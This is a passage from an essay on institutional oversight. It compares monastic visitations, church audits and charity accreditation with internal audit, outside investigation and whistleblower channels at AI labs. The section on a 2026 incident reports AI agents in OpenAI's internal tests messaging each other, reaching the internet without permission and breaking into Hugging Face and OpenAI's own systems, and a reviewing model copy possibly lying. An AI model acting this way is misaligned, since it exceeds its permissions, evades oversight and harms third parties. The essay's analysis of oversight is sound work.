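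Private interviews would have helped Ruth, the charity's bookkeeper, whose report on the family flights reached only the director's deputy. A visitor would have asked her directly. If he had also interviewed everyone else, the director could not easily have worked out who had talked.

The medieval visitor could remove unworthy officials, dismiss novices who were too young, and reduce the number of monks if the abbey couldn't support them all, but he couldn't depose the abbot without taking advice. English Heritage's *What were visitations?* describes how visitors to Hailes Abbey recorded their findings and read them to the assembled monks. Because the monks had heard the criticisms, the abbot couldn't quietly file them away, as the charity's trustees did with their accountant's letter.

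Modern visitors have less power than this suggests. IICSA's *English Benedictine Congregation*, from a British public inquiry into child sexual abuse, includes evidence that the congregation's president cannot take over a badly managed abbey and can only conduct a visitation to try to put things right. A Swiss visitor and an abbey's managing director told Rost and colleagues that visitations serve mainly to make a community reflect, and only secondarily to discipline it.

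### How long the abbeys lasted

Rost and colleagues collected data on all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys lasted 604 years on average. The researchers then ignored the years before 1000, left out temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This gave 150 abbeys with an average life of 463 years.

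| What happened to the abbey | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|
| Still open | 17% |
| Closed by outside forces, such as the Reformation | 53% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |
| Closed through mismanagement | 13% |
| Closed through a failure of control, including hostile takeovers | 7% |
| Became a collegiate church, whose members could own property | 6% |

Rost and colleagues count the last three groups, 40 abbeys in all, as failures of governance, and conclude that at most about a quarter of the abbeys failed this way. That share is hard to interpret because outside forces closed more than half of the abbeys before they could fail on their own. A rate per year is more informative. The abbeys' lifespans add up to about 69,000 years, so misgovernance ended roughly one abbey for every 1,700 years of operation. The most recent case was in 1862.

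Visitation may not explain this impressive record, because the abbeys also tested new members for years and let monks elect the abbot and vote on important business. The study has no comparison group of abbeys without visitors. Rost and colleagues also warn that monasteries are prone to groupthink, can come to depend on a few powerful people, and make it very hard to leave.

A bigger problem is that an abbey can survive for centuries while treating people terribly. In 2008 the researchers reported that they had searched media coverage and found no serious recent trouble at abbeys in the region. Two years later Thomas Pfister, a lawyer investigating the Bavarian abbey of Ettal, reported that monks had beaten or sexually abused more than 100 pupils at its boarding school over several decades. Ettal is still open, so it would count as a success in a study of lifespans.

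Visitation also failed pupils in England. The British inquiry reported in 2018 that monks at Ampleforth and Downside, two abbeys with well-known schools, had hidden allegations of child abuse to protect the Church's reputation. English Benedictine abbeys have visitations about every four years. Dom Richard Yeo, a former president of the congregation, told the inquiry that a visitation was something like an audit, but that its most important part was the quality of the monastery's spiritual life. A visitor who concentrates on spiritual life, and is entitled to truthful answers only from members of the order, can easily miss what is happening to pupils. If he hears of abuse, he has the same reasons as the monks to fear a scandal.

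A fellow monk is probably the best person to judge whether an abbot is neglecting the Rule, since an unbeliever would hardly know what to look for. The shared belief does more harm when the victims are outsiders and exposing the abbot would embarrass the whole Church.

### Outsiders with a checklist

Inspectors from outside the faith can also miss the most important decisions if their instructions are too narrow. In 2002 the Catholic bishops of the United States adopted a charter for protecting children and agreed to yearly audits of their dioceses. Since 2011 they have hired StoneBridge Business Partners, a consulting firm, to do the audits. Its auditors visit each diocese about once every three years and collect data in the years between. They check whether the diocese screens and trains its staff, reports allegations to the authorities, and has a board to advise the bishop on accusations.

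These questions mostly test whether a diocese has the right procedures and don't test whether the bishop was right to leave a particular priest in his parish. The Archdiocese of Philadelphia had passed its audits when a grand jury reported in February 2011 that at least 37 priests were still in ministry despite substantial accusations against them. The auditors had relied on what the archdiocese chose to show them, while the grand jury could force it to hand over files.

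The audits probably do some good, because a diocese that must report how many volunteers it has screened has a reason to screen them. But they are a weak check on bishops. The bishop of Lincoln, Nebraska, refused to take part for about a decade, and the other bishops couldn't make him. The charter also did not cover accusations against bishops, and Theodore McCarrick was one of its most prominent supporters. The Church's later procedure for such cases, *Vos estis lux mundi*, usually puts another bishop in charge.

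American evangelicals have an accreditor that shares their belief and depends on their money. Christian leaders founded the Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability (ECFA) in 1979 to reassure donors. To earn its seal, a ministry must affirm the evangelical faith, have a board with an independent majority, and meet standards for its accounts and fundraising. The ministry also pays ECFA an annual fee, which is higher for larger ministries.

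Gospel for Asia, a missionary charity based in Texas, was one of ECFA's first members and kept its accreditation for 36 years. ECFA expelled it in 2015 after finding it had broken several standards, including some on handling donations. The charity later paid $37 million to settle a lawsuit by donors, without admitting wrongdoing. In late 2018 ECFA visited Harvest Bible Chapel, a megachurch near Chicago whose finances the journalist Julie Roys had been investigating. After the visit, ECFA said the church was still in good standing. The elders fired the founding pastor, James MacDonald, in February 2019, and ECFA ended the church's accreditation two months later.

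In both cases, critics outside ECFA raised concerns before ECFA did. The Harvest case is more worrying because ECFA had gone to inspect the organization and still reassured donors. However, ECFA eventually expelled both organizations, and it has more than 2,000 other members, so two failures don't show that the seal is worthless.

### An auditor inside the lab

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that AI labs have internal auditors, as banks and other large companies already do. An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board. In the standard model that Schuett uses, the teams that build and run a product manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. The internal auditor examines whether both groups are doing their jobs and tells the board what she finds.

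An inspector could pick ten warnings from the past year and trace who received each one, what they did about it, and how long it took, without having to decide whether a model is dangerous. A board can't do this in a few meetings, and a chief executive has little reason to volunteer the results.

OpenAI could have benefited from such an auditor in 2026. That July, AI agents in its internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not see the significance of this. By the time OpenAI realized that its models were responsible for the break-in, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according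 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

An internal auditor might not have found the connection in time, since the first signs appeared only about six weeks before the July 5 problem. She would have had a better chance of finding earlier warnings that had been lost in the same way.

Schuett also notes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognize a practice that doesn't work. If a lab recruits its auditors the same way it recruits everyone else, they will probably share its belief. The lab could hire an outside firm instead, but it would then have to trust more outsiders with its secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between independence and information security. It also warns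 that frequent audits can create too much friction and that infrequent ones soon become irrelevant.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about what the agents did and why. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behavior. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the investigators read came from the last week of that period.

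OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The investigators used AI to help read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

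The most important limits concerned management. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. What the public knows about the missed warning in May therefore comes from OpenAI, and METR was not asked to find out who had received the warning or why it went no further. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page one. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

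OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR admitted that it needs good relations with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

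The forum LessWrong carried a version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, and some readers objected strongly. One praised the investigators' work but argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite METR again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate.

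A captured inspector would not have written this report, which describes about 700 of OpenAI's agents joining an attack on another company and sets out its own weaknesses at length. It is also a big improvement on METR's early work with the labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR should not be described as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because nondisclosure agreements gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. But METR still agreed to let OpenAI control which questions it asked, and an inspector's honesty can't make up for that restriction.

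METR's team had too much material to read in six days, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This created another problem, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose records it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. A reviewer may share the faults of agents that run on the same model, and using models from several developers might have reduced that risk.

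### Who should choose and pay the inspectors?

METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, takes a different view. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as inspectors are in established industries.

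Payment may matter less than who chooses the inspector. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the economists assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment shows that paid inspectors can be honest when the people they inspect don't control their fees, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

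AI labs could do something similar by contracting with assessors before anything goes wrong. Researchers have proposed several levels of audit, from a brief check of one system to continuous inspection that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessors protect the company against "self-confirmation" and describes the confidentiality and publication terms they work under.

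A lab has less opportunity to leave embarrassing parts out of an investigation if it signs such a contract before the incident. When OpenAI agreed on terms with METR on July 29, it already knew a good deal about what had happened and could choose dates and questions accordingly, though there is no evidence that it chose them to hide anything. A lab that signs a five-year contract in January can't know which scandal the assessor will investigate in July. The contract should let the assessor set the questions, interview staff without a manager present, and publish her conclusions after a short security review. The board's safety committee should choose her, and the chief executive should have no power to end the contract early.

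### Evaluators from the same circle

These arrangements would make assessors more independent of a lab's leaders and money, but not of its beliefs. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that METR, Apollo and similar groups belong to the "AI Safety" community, and argues that their work has ended up helping the AI companies. Its author calls that community a social cluster and counts himself part of it.

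Ties between AI companies and their outside inspectors are easy to find. Holden Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser to METR, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. He now works at Anthropic, and he co-founded the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which supplied one of the three investigators at OpenAI. The Next Web argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' own valuations, because the next wave of donations will come from people who grew rich on the companies' shares.

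None of this shows that anyone at METR or Redwood went easy on OpenAI. Several of the ties are to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so a reader could equally suspect the investigators of being too harsh. Those ties would be a more obvious problem if METR were inspecting Anthropic.

The main argument against requiring independence is that few independent people could do the work. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, explains that AI labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR, which she leads, therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs. A comment on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* adds that people often move between regulators and the industries they regulate. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, calls outside assessment of advanced models "relatively nascent", so there is no large pool of neutral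 experts to hire from.

Both sides have a point, partly because the "shared belief" is at least two beliefs. METR's staff and the labs' founders mostly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. This belief should make an inspector more suspicious, much as a monk's belief in the Rule helps him notice a lax abbot. Many people at the labs also believe that a careful company must stay ahead of less careful rivals, and an inspector who agrees has a reason to excuse a rushed release. The essay's author wants to prevent extinction but opposes the evaluators' strategy, which shows that someone can hold the first belief without the second. A lab's board should ask prospective inspectors about the second belief in particular.

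It could also separate technical knowledge from control of the inquiry. One of the LessWrong critics wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes without needing an airline's invitation. The agency has the same shortage of experts, since few people understand an aircraft as well as the company that built it. It lets the manufacturer's engineers help gather the facts, but its own staff analyze them and write the report. An inquiry at an AI lab could use METR's researchers in the same way. Its lead investigator could come from aviation or banking and have no friends at any lab and no opinion about who should win the race, though she would need much longer than six days.

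## What makes a whistleblower channel work?

An inspector who spends six days at a lab depends on the people who work there all year to tell her where to look. Many of them will keep quiet unless they know whom to tell and what might happen to them afterwards. A whistleblower channel is a defined route for reporting wrongdoing or danger, either inside the organization or to an outside authority. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing her or shutting her out of her team's work.

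### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that judges dismissed or companies settled for small sums. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find whoever started the exposure. By this rule, the credit for exposing Enron goes to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive who usually gets it.

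Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent and shareholders 3 percent. The true figure for employees is probably higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

Many of these employees suffered for speaking up. In 45 percent of the cases they exposed, they didn't give their names. Of those who did, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

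Financial rewards made a difference to whether employees reported fraud. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Someone who reports a dangerous AI model can't usually expect such a reward. If she owns shares in the lab, a report that delays the model may cost her money. A strong belief in AI safety might lead her to report it anyway, but we can't tell from the fraud cases how often that would happen.

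In 2002, partly because of Enron, Congress gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this made employees more likely to expose fraud.

### Why few reports can be a bad sign

Two accounting professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, tested whether a board should be pleased when nobody uses the company's hotline for a year. Their study, published in 2020, used nearly two million internal reports from about 1,000 listed companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. The reports came from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for other companies.

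*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier version of the professors' study, which covered just over 900 companies. Companies whose hotlines got more use had less legal trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9 percent less money paid in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent. Staff at companies with more hotline use made no more reports to regulators than staff elsewhere.

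The number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them people report. This may explain why the companies with busier hotlines weren't the ones with more lawsuits. Suppose one company has 200 problems and its frightened staff report 5 percent of them, so its board hears of 10. Another company has only 100 problems, but its staff report 40 percent of them, so its board hears of 40.

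The study doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies with busy hotlines were also more profitable, and companies whose rules protected managers from shareholders used their hotlines less. Good managers may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch didn't see the names or wording in the reports, so their results mostly concern everyday complaints, such as harassment and theft, and don't show how companies handled accusations against a chief executive.

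A lack of reports is even harder to interpret in an organization whose members share a cause, because loyalty can keep people quiet when nobody has threatened them. A board can roughly estimate how much it is missing by anonymously surveying staff about whether they saw a serious problem in the past year and whether they reported it.

Some hotlines don't work. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible false accounting, bribery, harassment and discrimination. At 20 percent of the companies he ran into at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. When he got through, more than 90 percent of companies responded promptly, and he concluded that cynics exaggerate how often companies ignore reports.

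Answering a report is much easier than investigating it, though. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft. Nobody had properly investigated them. The theft cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

### When the complaint is about the chief executive

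Most companies send hotline reports to their compliance, legal or personnel staff. These staff can handle a complaint about a thieving cashier, but they usually work, directly or indirectly, for the chief executive. Complaints at Oxfam in Haiti stopped with managers under a country director who was himself using prostitutes. A complaint about the top leader therefore has to go to someone whose pay and job the leader doesn't control, such as an independent director. It has to go there automatically, so that the compliance chief doesn't have to decide whether to accuse her own boss.

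Directors can also handle whistleblower reports poorly. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. These directors found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, especially when an allegation threatened directors' reputations. They put significant resources into investigating the same allegation when it came from a named source.

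This is a problem because many employees won't accuse a chief executive under their own names. Hotline software can reduce it by letting an investigator question someone without knowing who they are. Ruth, the charity's bookkeeper, could then say which month's card statement to look at, and the statement would be equally good evidence no matter who had pointed it out. A board could also require its members to write down why they declined to pursue an anonymous report.

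Deadlines matter because otherwise a board can keep reviewing a complaint until the employee has resigned or the company has released the model. Feedback lets the employee know whether anyone investigated. Without it, she can't tell whether the board rejected her complaint for good reasons or somebody lost it, and her colleagues will probably assume that nobody investigated.

Nearly every company forbids retaliation, but the accused leader must not be the one who enforces the ban. People who complain internally face a considerable risk. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, cites evidence that whistleblowers had first reported internally in 75 percent of successful SEC cases and 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented. These figures describe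 different groups, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, which is that people who first reported internally suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who went straight to the SEC. A higher rate makes sense because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about.

American law sometimes makes the problem worse. The Supreme Court has held that people who report to their employer but not to the SEC don't qualify for protection under Dodd-Frank, the main law on rewards for reporting securities fraud.

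Employees need a way to report problems outside the company. Erika Cheung raised concerns with Theranos's managers without result, then wrote to the laboratory regulator, and a federal inspection followed. An outside channel can also improve the internal one, because directors have more reason to investigate a complaint if they know the attorney general may read it and investigate first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

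OpenAI published a three-page reporting policy in October 2024, after a public row over its exit agreements. It replaced this with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, which covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks.

| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
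|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services | Employees and board members, and apparently outside research partners |
| Reportable matters | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover the rest |
| Usual recipient | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
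| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints about top leaders | No separate route | To the president, if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Published data on outcomes | None | None, but a commitment to monitor and review the system |

OpenAI's policy is the broader of the two, since an employee may report a safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule. But OpenAI handles these reports differently from reports of misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, normally gives an update within 30 days, and may check for retaliation about a month after closing the case. For a safety concern, there is no deadline or formal investigation. Instead, compliance staff consult experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

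Suppose an engineer thinks Sam Altman has approved an unsafe model. Altman is normally the right person to make that decision, and he may have read every test result. The Compliance team could close the case without anyone asking whether he made a good decision. The team could also refer the concern to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but the policy doesn't require it to refer the concern, and it doesn't give the engineer a right to appeal to the committee herself.

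Misconduct by Altman would raise a similar problem. OpenAI promises to rule out conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and it may notify the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on any discipline. For a chief executive, that can only mean the board, and the policy would be stronger if OpenAI stated this explicitly.

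OpenAI also advises employees who dislike a decision to ask themselves whether leaders made it "with good intent", on sound reasoning and after real debate. If so, their disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for everyday arguments at a research lab. But people who share a cause with their leader are quick to assume he means well, as the charity's treasurer was when she saw the receipts for the flights.

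At Anthropic, founders handle complaints about top leaders. When the company published its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders. A complaint about him goes to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a founder and is the chief executive's sister. AIWI describes no similar exception for a complaint about the chief executive. Anthropic could send such complaints to one of its trustees, who own no shares and don't work for him.

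The narrow scope is also a problem because Anthropic can change what counts as a breach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, after several revisions. Until February 2026, an employee who thought the company was training a model it couldn't make safe might have reported a broken promise to pause. Now that Anthropic has dropped that promise, she would have to find another breach to report. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns on its website, but it describes the anonymous channel as one for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California law. Anthropic's unpublished policies may cover anonymous reports about that framework, but outsiders can't check.

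### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to get AI companies to publish their reporting policies. Publication would let employees judge a channel before they needed it and let outside experts point out faults. As part of the campaign, AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of its 2024 policy, and OpenAI said it was already rewriting it.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It also found that OpenAI hadn't explained how independent the Compliance team is of executives or offered any way to appeal. Only the European appendix requires a whistleblower's consent before the company shares her identity. AIWI acknowledged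 that OpenAI might do more in practice than it had written down.

AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its whistleblower policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The praise is slightly generous, since a California law requiring large labs to have an anonymous channel took effect two weeks later. But the law doesn't require labs to publish their policies, and most haven't. In late 2025, a review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found no public whistleblower policy at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs.

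These companies may still have working channels. Google's and Meta's codes of conduct tell employees where to report concerns and forbid retaliation, and xAI described its arrangements to the institute in a survey. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had responded to the campaign by sending his group a cease-and-desist letter. He wouldn't name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

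No lab regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic informally gave METR some figures on the use of its channel, according to AIWI. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and whether whistleblowers were satisfied. These figures would be useful only if readers remember Stubben and Welch's finding, because if the public treats every report as a scandal, a lab can improve its numbers by discouraging reports.

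### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law in the United States to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to lab staff what the law covers. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the same kind of job who has the authority to fix the problem.

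The danger must be extreme. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Those kinds include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The section also defines critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

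SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have protected more people than SB 53 because it defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

All other California employees have to rely on an older law, which protects them if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation by their employer. SB 53 gives them more to report under that law. It requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Any California employee who sees the company ignore its framework can therefore report a breach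 of the law. But the company writes the framework, so it has a reason to promise less.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let protected staff report anonymously through an internal channel and to update them every month on the investigation. Developers must also give their officers and directors summaries of the reports every quarter, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The summaries are valuable because directors hear of a complaint even if the chief executive wants to keep it from them. OpenAI's written policy promises neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly summaries, according to AIWI. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who sues successfully, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

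The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects more kinds of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, when they report breaches of EU law. They may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if they reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that, from that August, people with contracts under EU law could enforce these protections when reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, also has an online form for whistleblowers.

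OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of an EU code of practice, which commits them not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks. Meta has not signed. But much of these companies' staff works in California, where the Directive will rarely help.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, August 2026) urged Congress to expand the proposals then pending.

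Congress could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. If the final text overrides SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower rules, lab staff will lose protection.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or broken regulations. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that these laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated.

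SB 53 closes this gap only for staff who manage catastrophic risks. Suppose an engineer who maintains OpenAI's servers had been the first to notice its agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, and her managers had told her to forget it. The agents broke into Hugging Face within weeks, but nobody had been hurt when she noticed them, and she would have struggled to show that 50 lives or $1 billion were at stake. If her job didn't include managing such risks, she would also have had to identify a law or published rule that OpenAI had broken.

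A federal law could protect reports of serious danger whether or not they involve a crime, but it would be hard to word. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a law about threats to public health might cover some catastrophic risks and miss others, such as AI that is unusually good at persuading people. If the wording is too broad, almost any employee who loses an argument about a release could claim to be a whistleblower.

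Even a well-written law leaves employees with the problem of proving retaliation. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in early 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the staff who remain will notice. An employer may also have a good reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained, so a law can't simply forbid such dismissals.

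### Trade secrets and security

Employers have a serious argument for limiting what staff may disclose. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and it forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. It justifies this partly on the grounds that its technology is important to national security. A researcher who thinks a model can help people make weapons might describe the evidence in enough detail to help someone make one. A company also can't take back a secret once a newspaper has printed it, even if the researcher turns out to be wrong.

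Executives also fear that their companies will become unmanageable if anyone who dislikes a decision can publish internal documents and call it whistleblowing. The worry is realistic at a lab where hundreds of people have strong and conflicting opinions about AI risk.

But these arguments apply mainly to leaks to the press and the public. Directors can already see the company's secrets, and an attorney general can keep a file confidential. Security is therefore no good reason for a lab to keep complaints from its own board, and only a weak reason to keep them from a regulator with secure premises. OpenAI accepts much of this, since its policy lets employees go to the authorities without telling the company first but lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

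A good internal channel may also help labs reduce leaks. James Ball, a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, wrote in Transformer that almost all of the whistleblowers he has dealt with had tried an official channel before contacting the media. He doesn't meet the people whose complaints were resolved that way, so he can't say how many there are.

An employee may not know whether her worry is serious enough to report. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets her anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. This avoids the employers' main objection, but the experts may be unable to tell whether a danger is real without the confidential details.

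## What happened to AI lab staff who raised concerns?

Daniel Kokotajlo studied the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI until April 2024, when he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement promising never to disparage the company. He refused, even though he stood to lose equity he had already earned, which Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million.

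### A price on criticism

Start-ups often pay employees partly in equity that "vests", or becomes theirs, over several years. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave, but at OpenAI this could depend on signing the exit agreement, which also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. According to Whistleblower Network News, Vox obtained and published the documents in May 2024.

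Sam Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the equity provision, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such provisions. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely. OpenAI may also never have taken anyone's equity, but it had no need to carry out the threat against people who signed.

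OpenAI gave the agreement to departing staff whether or not they had complained, so it wasn't retaliation against a particular person. It may still have silenced more people than any dismissal did, but nobody can count them because the people who signed couldn't say they had.

In The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, Jacob Hilton, another former employee, gave the company credit for the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". In July, according to Press Herald (2024), OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had filed a complaint alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to go to the authorities and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In a letter published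 by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

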